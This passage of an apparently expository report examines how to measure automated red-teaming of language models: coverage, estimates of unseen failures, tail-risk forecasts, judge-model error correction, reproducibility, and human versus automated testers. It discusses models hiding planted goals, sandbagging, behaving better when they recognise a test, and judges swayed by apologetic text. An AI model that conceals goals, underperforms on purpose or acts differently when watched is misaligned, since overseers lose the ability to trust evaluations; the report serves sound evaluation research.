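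The counts also grow with effort, so a fair comparison needs a fixed budget. In their 2025 learning-based study, Wei and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied cybersecurity agents) compared their program with three human experts and three simpler methods, all with the same number of queries. The program starts with selected examples in six categories and has a language model write new prompts and vary them. It keeps prompts that work well or add variety, and it has to find failures across the categories.

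| Method | Confirmed failures | Categories with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-based program | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| Ready-made attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |

The program found 47 failures, almost four times as many as the experts, who found none in which the model's written reasoning was plausible but misleading. Category coverage is not very informative when the categories are broad, as the bottom four rows show. The templates found 18 failures but reached all six categories, so they score the same on coverage as the program.

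Wei and colleagues also ran their program without the requirement to cover the categories. It still found 44 failures, but in only two of the six categories. The diversity score of its prompts barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.78, even though four categories had no failures. This is good evidence that testers need to measure variety and coverage separately. Without the requirement for variety, the program found 39 failures in four categories, and its diversity score fell to 0.42.

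Letting the program use more prompts revealed few additional failures. It found 47 with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit.

The main results come from a single target, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers used two older models only to check for similar trends, so the fourfold advantage may not hold elsewhere. They also chose the six categories their own program had to cover, and defined some loosely. In one published example of "data exfiltration", the model invented realistic personal details instead of leaking real ones.

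A fixed budget also forces testers to choose among coverage, variety and realism. Hu and colleagues found that a program can fill more cells by relying on a few effective tricks, which reduces variety, or by using phrases that no real user would write. They suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, variety when collecting attacks for safety training, and realism when estimating how often a product breaks its own rules.

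### Estimating what is still unseen

Suppose a program has made 2,000 successful attacks on the phone company's chat, and someone has sorted them by type of failure. If 60 of the attacks are each the only example of their type, the next successful attack has about a $60/2{,}000 = 3\%$ chance of being a new type.

This is because the last of the 2,000 attacks was new only if none of the other 1,999 were of the same type. Exactly 60 of the 2,000 attacks are the only one of their type. If the attacks are independent and come from the same source, any of them was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was new is 3%. The chance for the next one is almost the same.

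The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next observation is a new type as roughly $s/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations so far and $s$ is the number that are the only example of their type. It grew out of work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing on breaking German Enigma ciphers. The estimate is slightly too high on average. If type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the average value of $s/n$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, while the average true chance is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$.

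*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using the estimate to decide when software is ready for release. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%. The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound, but that is true only on average, since it was too low in 43% of the simulated samples of that size.

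The 3% figure also doesn't measure how many types of failure remain or how bad they are. It could come from one fairly common type that the program happened to miss, or from thousands of extremely rare ones.

The estimate applies only to what the program can produce. If a program that writes only in English has a 3% chance that its next success will be a new type, that figure doesn't apply to attacks in Urdu. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) therefore calculates a separate estimate for each source and uses them to choose which source to try next. A tester with several automated attackers could do the same. If one has a 3% chance of finding something new and another has a 15% chance, she should use the second.

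The estimate doesn't describe ordinary customers either. *STADS* (2018) applies it to *fuzzing*, in which a program sends software huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to look for crashes. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the result then depends on how the program picks its inputs. To estimate the share of customers who will run into a new failure, the phone company would need a record of the failures customers have had.

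The calculation also assumes that every attack comes from the same distribution, but an attacker that learns changes as it goes. A tester can stop the training and draw a fresh sample, though the result will describe only that version of the attacker. Even then, the estimate can be low because the attacker repeats itself. If it has settled on five tricks that each expose one type of failure, and has used each trick 400 times, none of its 2,000 successes is the only one of its type, so the estimate is 0%. A low estimate is therefore less trustworthy if the attacks have also become less varied.

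The same idea applies to elicitation. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of the estimate to work out how many different answers a model could give to an open-ended prompt, including those it hasn't given yet.

### From a small sample to deployment

Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next attempt will find a new type. A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be when a model receives far more queries than anyone tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to forecast this.

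A query that gets a safe reply once may occasionally get a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful reply the query's *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by sampling many replies to the query. Even if every reply in an ordinary test was safe, these probabilities show which queries are most likely to get a harmful reply.

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the worst flood in a century, describes how such extremes grow as the sample gets larger. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then assume that at the top end, the share of queries $S(\psi)$ with a score above $\psi$ follows a straight line:

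$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they set $S$ to $1/n$, solve for $\psi$ and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose the tester has 1,000 queries, and the top 1% have probabilities above $10^{-4}$ and the top 0.1% above $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the straight line implies that it will keep shrinking by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

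| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query draws a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-4}$, or 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | $10^{-3}$, or 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.69}$, or about 2% | Forecast |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones. A low forecast would give a developer false confidence.

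Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other harmful reply. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across all queries. This chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because many small chances add up.

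The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and differ only in number. If the phone company tests with questions from ordinary customers, the forecast applies to many more ordinary customers, but not to a stalker who changes his approach after each refusal. The researchers also tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the original number of queries, whereas widely used models handle billions a day. Because the line depends on only ten scores, a slightly different sample can also change the forecast a lot.

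Later work has mostly kept the assumption about the distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 309 queries, with 25 paraphrases each, to make reliable forecasts about the other 70%. This is a useful check on the statistics, but both parts came from the same pool. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that a small sample gives a more accurate forecast of its worst results.

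These forecasts could complement the simulation of ordinary use that OpenAI ran for GPT-5.6. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such simulations lose precision as failures become rarer.

### Risks outside the benchmark

None of these measures can detect a risk that somebody left off the list. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automated attackers beat people on standard benchmarks, but disputes that human testers are becoming unnecessary. A benchmark includes only the harms, attacks and settings that its designers chose, and most designers write in English with American or British law in mind. Gaikwad uses the term *threat-model coverage gap* for the difference between the people a threat model covers and the people who use the system.

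Gaikwad compares this with cryptography, where for about 20 years academics judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson examined cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it exploited badly built systems, deployment mistakes or human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later discovered attacks that recover a secret key by timing a computer or measuring its power consumption. Better mathematical attacks wouldn't have revealed these weaknesses.

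The other main comparison is with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen while the device showed a normal level. This example fits Gaikwad's argument less well, because researchers had already documented the problem in 2005, but manufacturers didn't fix the devices.

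Gaikwad proposes evaluating red teaming on two axes. One is how efficiently testers search a given threat model, where automation does well. The other is how quickly they find kinds of harm that nobody had listed. At the phone company, a program might fill the existing grid overnight and score well on the first axis, while a domestic-violence charity might score well on the second by pointing out that an abuser may share the victim's account. The distinction seems useful, but as with any count of failure types, a team could improve its score on the second axis by splitting one harm into five.

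Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe replies (9.3%) to 375 machine translations of those requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad reports that a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance, but the calculation treats the five translations of each request as independent, which overstates the certainty. A small model judged the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the ones in Yoruba.

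The experiment is reasonable evidence that testing only in English misses failures, but weak evidence that programs can't find those failures. Programs did the translating, testing and judging in about two hours on a laptop, and a person only had to choose the languages. The experiment also used an existing list of harms, so it couldn't show that any were missing.

It is harder to assess whether a program can find a missing category by itself. Brown and colleagues' program can propose unlisted weaknesses, but people still supply its starting benchmark and a description of the subject. A language model could also help with threat modelling by reading product documents, local laws and customer complaints, then suggesting new rows for the grid. I expect this would catch obvious omissions, such as a widely spoken language. It would be less reliable for harms that people rarely write about, and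 public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news.

Gaikwad proposes a fair test of the claim but hasn't run it. The test would compare an automated attacker that starts from an English-centred list with evaluators who know the local setting. The claim would be wrong if the attacker found local harms at the same rate as the evaluators.

Human teams can have the same gap. People wrote the benchmarks that Gaikwad criticises, and human cryptographers overlooked cash-machine fraud. Gaikwad also cites research in which evaluators tended to catch the failures that their own backgrounds had prepared them for. Replacing a program with a team of English-speaking experts would therefore do little to help users in Lagos or Dhaka. The argument supports involving more kinds of people in writing threat models much more strongly than it supports having people write more of the attacks.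 UbuntuGuard, a benchmark Gaikwad cites, took this approach with queries from 155 experts in African countries, and found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

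## Whether an automated result can be trusted

A program can test every cell of a grid and still report the wrong failure rate. Its judge may misclassify the replies, or the target model may behave differently in a simulation than it does with customers. The EU's Code therefore calls for three kinds of rigour in model evaluations. *Internal validity* means the result is accurate in the test setting and free from errors of method. *External validity* means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. *Reproducibility* means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

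Automation can help or harm a test's accuracy, repeatability and realism. A program can run enough tests to make random error very small, but it will repeat a judge's mistake in every test. It can replay old tests exactly, but the company that hosts the target model may have changed the model since. It can also simulate thousands of situations that would be expensive to stage, but the simulations may be unrealistic, and the model may detect that they are simulations.

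### The judge's mistakes

Suppose a program collects 100,000 replies, and 100 of them are real failures. Its judge catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. It therefore flags 95 real failures and 999 harmless replies, so only about 9% of the flags are real. A tester who reports the share of flagged replies as the failure rate will get 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

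She can correct this if she knows how often the judge errs. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate and $p$ the share of replies flagged. Let $q_1$ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of failures it catches, and $q_0$ its *specificity*, the share of harmless replies it leaves alone. Flags come from both failures and harmless replies, so

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

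In the example, this gives $(0.01094 + 0.99 - 1)/(0.99 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.001$, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges. People label a sample of replies, called a calibration set, and the tester uses it to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$.

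The correction works poorly for rare failures. If the tester thinks the judge wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless replies instead of 1%, her estimate of the failure rate doubles to about 0.2%. If she thinks it wrongly flags 1.1%, her estimate falls below zero. To measure the judge's error rate on harmless replies to within 0.1 percentage points, she would need people to label about 38,000 of them.

Reading all 1,094 flagged replies would take much less work and would identify the 95 real failures among them, but not the five that the judge missed. Checking 1,000 unflagged replies would probably find none of those five either. By the rule of three, even if that check found no failures, there could still be about 300 among the remaining unflagged replies.

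For common failures, the correction needs far fewer labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of replies tested, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless replies and failures that people labelled. Running more tests shrinks only the first term. Once the program has run a huge number of tests, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. In one of their examples, with a judge that was right about 90% of one kind of answer and 70% of the other, about 200 labels were enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

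They also suggest first labelling about ten replies of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. When failures are rare, that is usually the harmless replies, because $(1-\theta)^2$ is close to 1 and $\theta^2$ is close to 0.

### Judges and adversarial text

A judge model that agrees with people on ordinary replies may do much worse on replies to attacks, which can be garbled, evasive or only partly compliant. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests this with 6,642 human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using five methods that ranged from plain requests to machine-generated strings. They compared four judge models' decisions with the human labels.

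On average, the judges were right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. Their accuracy also depended on which model wrote the reply. One judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests, and about 58% of the replies from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for flagging a reply as harmful didn't solve the problem. For replies from Llama, the chance that another judge would score a harmful reply above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

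These figures probably understate how well judges perform in normal use. To save effort, people labelled only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out most of the obvious refusals, and every harmless reply in it was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The four judges were also older, specialised models, so a current frontier model might do better. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but its percentages for the two are the other way round. If the counts are right, as the distribution of ratings suggests, only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct.

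Using several judges didn't fix the errors. Their average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings, and on some requests almost all the judges agreed and were wrong. A panel helps when its members make unrelated mistakes, but these judges tended to misjudge the same replies.

Model judges can also be easy to manipulate. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that this was true whether they scored one reply or compared two, and that their resistance depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

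Automated search makes a judge's mistakes matter more because it selects for them. Suppose a target model never fails, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the program samples 100 replies to a request and counts any flag as a successful attack, it has a 63% chance of reporting a success that didn't happen. Best-of-N, a method in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, samples up to 10,000 replies. In one comparison, it looked like the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers adjusted for the share of flags that were real.

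An attacker that trains on the judge's scores can go wrong in the same way. In the study, more rounds of optimisation didn't consistently produce replies that people rated as more harmful. A tester can reduce the problem by collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are real and the judge's errors are independent, there is about a 71% chance that at least one of five flags is real. The tester can also score the final results with a judge that wasn't used in the search, and have people check a sample.

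### Different errors for different models

A judge with the same accuracy on two models can still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models fail half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies. The middle columns below follow from their figures.

| | Failures caught | Harmless replies flagged | True failure rate | Measured failure rate |
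|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar problem in published work, where two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same work, the choice of judge also reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

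Correcting for the judge's errors can introduce a new error if the tester uses the same calibration set for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies when this happens. The correction formula divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose decisions are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by $J$ magnifies any mismatch between the calibration set and the model, by a factor of ten when $J$ is 0.1.

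Fiedler tested two judges on exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, each judge did about equally well on both models' answers. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is too low to distinguish from guessing. Using one calibration set to correct both models' scores led to the wrong conclusion, with high confidence, that the less accurate model was better. In simulations where the judge's quality differed enough between models, this shared correction was worse than no correction.

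These were exam questions, but the arithmetic is the same for red teaming. The tester needs human labels for each model she compares, at least until she has shown that the judge treats them alike. If she has those labels, another method, PPI++, is more stable with a weak judge. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

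Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the failure rate people found in the calibration set, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ are the shares the judge flagged in the calibration and test sets, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people find failures in 10% of the calibration set, and the judge flags 14% of that set and 16% of the test set. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 11%.

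### One model family in every role

Researchers often use closely related models as attacker, target and judge. Padmakumar and colleagues trained a Qwen3 attacker, used Qwen3 models to write the scoring rubrics and judge many of the attacks, and included Qwen3 among the targets. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o for all three roles.

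If the attacker, target and judge come from the same model family, they may share a blind spot. When a target gives dangerous advice because it wasn't trained to recognize the danger, a judge with the same training may pass it. A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. Chouldechova and colleagues note that other researchers have documented this bias. During training, the attacker may learn tricks that work only on that family.

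It is hard to tell how much a judge's accuracy suffers when it grades a model from its own family. In biology, Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a $J$ of 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, showed a similar gap, so Gemma's answers may simply have been harder to grade.

Using a judge from another family is a sensible precaution but doesn't replace human labels. Padmakumar and colleagues also tested their attacker on new goals with garak's own detectors. They had kept these detectors out of training, so the attacker at least couldn't have learned to exploit them.

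### Comparing success rates

Two attack success rates aren't comparable if they were measured with different numbers of attempts, even if the judge is perfect. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, so one paper could report 1% and another 63% for the same attack on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. Adding more patients would make both figures more precise, but they still wouldn't be comparable.

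The average success rate also isn't enough to predict what happens when somebody keeps trying. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts with an average success rate of 1%. Every prompt might work 1% of the time, or one prompt might always work while the other 99 never do. If she picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times, her chance of at least one success is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. If she sends each prompt once, the chances are 63% and 100%.

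Freenor and colleagues generated 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to see how success varies between attacks. Many almost never worked, but some worked much more often. They then showed a language model pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates, and had it improve the instructions for writing attacks. This helped more than using pairs in which each attack was classified by a single attempt, probably because a weak attack sometimes succeeds by luck.

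The spread of success rates across requests can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's replies and found that about 20% of single attempts succeeded under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness. Some requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, so 49 tries often included a success.

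Near-duplicate attempts are not independent. If a program rewords one idea 100 times, most of the versions will probably work if the idea is good and fail if it isn't. A formula from survey sampling gives the approximate number of independent tests that $n$ related tests are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two versions. With $\rho = 0.5$, 100 versions are worth about two independent tests.

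Suppose a program runs 1,000 tests without finding a failure, but they consist of 100 versions each of ten ideas. At the same correlation, they are worth about 20 independent tests. The tester can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14%, although the rule of three applied to 1,000 tests would suggest 0.3%. (The correlation is difficult to estimate from a clean run, so she may have to borrow it from earlier tests that did find failures.)

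Some test sets include requests that aren't clearly harmful, and a high success rate on those requests shows mainly that the model answers reasonable questions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that it included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that complying with only one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were fine.

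### Running the same test 400 times

Automation helps reproducibility most clearly by making tests easy to repeat. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models each try 100 times to break into an intentionally insecure test server, with the same instructions and server configuration every time. A run counted as a full success if the model exploited all three of the server's vulnerable services.

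| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Different sequences of attack stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 69 |

Someone who ran GPT-4o-mini once would have learned very little, because it succeeded only slightly more often than it failed and took a different route almost every time. Earlier studies of this kind typically used one to ten runs per model. With five successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 26 percentage points either side of 50%. With 100 runs, the margin is about 10 points, and reducing it to 5 would take nearly 400 runs per model.

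Repeating an experiment doesn't protect against errors in its set-up. Anthropic's servers were overloaded during part of the experiment, and 91 of the 1,135 calls to Claude failed, which cut 39 runs short. Erdem's software recorded the failed calls as refusals, and an early draft of the paper gave Claude a refusal rate of 42%. When he read the full logs, he found that Claude hadn't refused at all. It fully succeeded in all 61 runs that the outage didn't interrupt, so the 61% in the table reflects the outage more than Claude's behavior.

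The comparison between models has other weaknesses. Because of an oversight, Claude ran with a higher randomness setting than the other three. The Qwen model had access to its whole history, while the others had only the most recent exchanges. The software also pushed models to move on when they got stuck, so the results reflect the software as well as the models.

People can find such problems only if they have the records. Erdem published the logs, code and server configuration, which is close to what the EU's Code suggests as evidence of reproducibility. Outsiders can recheck his analysis, but they may not be able to repeat the experiment, because companies update and withdraw hosted models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives this as a reason for testing only open-weight models. It also reports that providers often suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful text to commercial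 models to be judged.

### Tests with known answers

When a program finds no failures, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many it would have caught. The phone company could estimate this by making 20 altered copies of its chat, each with a different weakness, and giving them to an auditing agent together with some unaltered copies. If the agent finds 14 of the 20 weaknesses, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. The unaltered copies show how often it raises a false alarm. The company can also test a judge by mixing known failures into the replies the judge scores.

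In 2025, Anthropic tested three auditing agents on models with planted behaviours. The first investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and identified the goal in 13% of its investigations. This rose to 42% when a separate agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. The second of the three wrote tests for a given behaviour, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it 88% of the time. The third searched broadly for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

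The 13% and 88% differ largely because testing for a described behaviour is far easier than discovering an unknown goal. If the first agent found no hidden goal, even after several attempts, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model had none. The third agent's score is promising, but it is based on only ten behaviours, so the confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

AISI's later sandbagging games show why the unaltered models are necessary. The team looking for the two sandbaggers initially flagged all three harmless models as well. If the games had included only sandbaggers, the team's readiness to flag models would have been mistaken for an ability to detect sandbagging.

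Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant one distinct behaviour at a time, whereas a real fault may be faint or appear only in combination with something else. But they sometimes train a model to conceal what they planted, and most ordinary faults aren't hidden on purpose. An auditing agent's detection rate on planted behaviours therefore applies to weaknesses like those. A tester should plant several kinds, including some that the agent's developers haven't seen, because otherwise they may tune the agent to the benchmark.

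### Realism and evaluation awareness

An accurate, repeatable result can still be a poor guide to real use. Erdem's server had weak passwords and other deliberate flaws, so the figures don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record whether a model complied with a harmful request. Instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful, so the labels don't measure how much the replies would help a criminal.

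A test can also be unrepresentative because the target model recognises it as a test, which is called *evaluation awareness*. The model may then follow its rules more carefully than usual, or perform below its ability. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of situations of some kind in real use. If it recognises 40% of the simulated versions and always behaves well in those, the measured rate will be 6%. If a more realistic simulation halves recognition to 20%, the measured rate will be 8%, although the model hasn't changed.

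This can also distort comparisons between models. If a newer model would misbehave just as often but recognises 80% of the simulations, its measured rate will be 2%, and the developer may conclude that its safety training worked. Running more tests will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number, because the model will recognise about the same share of them.

Researchers usually measure whether models recognise tests by how often they say they may be in one. Anthropic used *Petri 2.0* to cut such remarks from Claude models by about half, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If developers train models on transcripts and penalise these remarks, the models could stop making them while still recognising tests.

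To test whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a tester can keep the scenario the same and vary only the clues that it is a test, such as implausible dates or an unnatural writing style. If the model behaves better when the clues are present, the tester has evidence that awareness of testing affects its behaviour and a rough idea of how much. Comparing conversations where the model mentions a test with those where it doesn't is less reliable, because models are probably most suspicious in the strangest scenarios, which may also provoke the worst behaviour.

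Testers can also start from real material. OpenAI's method of regenerating replies in past ChatGPT conversations avoids many of the clues that a scenario is invented, and the Dish add-on for Petri puts the model inside a real coding product. However, past conversations include few rare situations, such as a model discovering fraud, and the users in them were responding to an older model.

Poor realism can make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. Some models in Anthropic's pilot reported harmless behaviour as wrongdoing because the files resembled a familiar story about a cover-up. An artificial scenario like this can provoke an action that the model would rarely take in real use. A tester who knows only that a simulation was unrealistic therefore can't tell whether the true rate of a behaviour is higher or lower than the measured one.

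### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring before they start, check that their requests really are harmful, and publish the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method. They warn that it is often impossible to repair a bad comparison afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records. A report on an automated test should state at least:

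- the threat model, and what counted as a failure
- the versions and settings of the attacker, target and judge, and the dates of the tests
- the number of attempts per goal, with success as a share of attempts and as a share of goals
- how many of the attempts were near-duplicates
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each target, and how many human labels these rest on
- a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge
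- how many planted failures the program found, and how often it raised a false alarm on a clean model
- how the test differed from real use, and how often the target appeared to recognise it
- which runs crashed or were cut short, how the testers counted them, and who can inspect the logs

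## How human and automated testers compare

In some studies comparing human and automated testers, automation found more failures, while in others people broke systems that programs couldn't. Much of the difference comes from which conditions each study held equal for people and programs.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Suppose the phone company has a skilled tester and a program each try to get the chat to reveal an address. (The numbers are invented.) In an hour, the tester holds 20 conversations, gets an address in one and earns $50. The program holds 2,000 conversations at five cents each and gets an address in ten.

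The human tester succeeds in 5% of conversations, ten times the program's rate of 0.5%. But the program finds ten times as many leaks per hour and five times as many per dollar, since each of its leaks costs $10 instead of $50. If all ten of the program's leaks come from one trick and the tester's one leak comes from another, however, each has found one weakness.

All of these figures are correct, so a study has to state whether it held attempts, time or money equal. Both sides should also have the same access to the target, the same knowledge of its safeguards, the same goals and the same judge. Skill is the hardest to match, because human testers can be beginners or specialists and automated testers range from GPT-2 to a current frontier model.

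The comparison also depends on whether a study measures the success of one person or of a crowd. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. A program that gets a single run is at a large disadvantage compared with that crowd, even if it is better than any one person in it.

None of the following studies holds all of this equal.

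### People with scripts and people without

Much of the case for automation rests on Crucible, a free website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. Players try to extract a hidden string from each system. The site confirms a success by checking the string, so it doesn't rely on a judge model that could make mistakes.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of the site's challenges, treating each user's work on a challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they automated at least some of the work, and 47.6% of those they did entirely by hand.

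A person was behind every case, so this comparison is between people who used scripts and people who typed their requests. "Automated" mostly means that someone used a script to send many requests, often variations on an idea.

The users also chose their own methods. Those who wrote scripts probably knew more about computer security than the average user and were more determined. Many users were casual. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41.1% never solved anything.

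How the researchers identified automation makes this problem worse. They inferred it from the logs, and their initial rules labelled sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so people who gave up quickly mostly counted as manual testers. If a user failed by hand and then succeeded with a script, the whole case counted as automated.

Mulla and colleagues acknowledge another selection effect. Automation was more common on harder challenges, because people rarely write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. This can't explain automation's higher success rate, since automated cases did better on 25 of the 30 individual challenges. But the samples for individual challenges are tiny. On one called "turtle", the success rates were 75% with automation and 8% without, and the 75% represents about three of four people.

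Automated sessions contained far more attempts than manual ones. The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. But 472.5 can't be the average for all 868 sessions classed as automated, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. If the manual figure is right, the automated average was about 72, which is still nine times as many.

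Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The paper describes manual attempts as 5.2 times faster, although the ratio is nearly 8. It also reports that only 5.2% of users automated, but elsewhere it gives 3–5% of users and 5.2% of attacks. The 5.2% is probably the share of cases with automation, since those 347 cases are about 5.2% of the total.

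The data support the fairly narrow conclusion that people who script their attacks solve more puzzles of this kind. These puzzles suit scripts unusually well, because players can make hundreds of attempts and know at once when they have succeeded. All seven researchers listed Dreadnode as their employer. The company runs Crucible and makes automated red-teaming software, so it benefits if readers conclude that automation works.

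### Agents working alone

A second Dreadnode study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 models on 70 Crucible challenges without a person directing them. The models got the same instructions that people get. Most had ten runs at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges (61%) at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of its runs. On the hardest challenges, it succeeded in 14% of runs.

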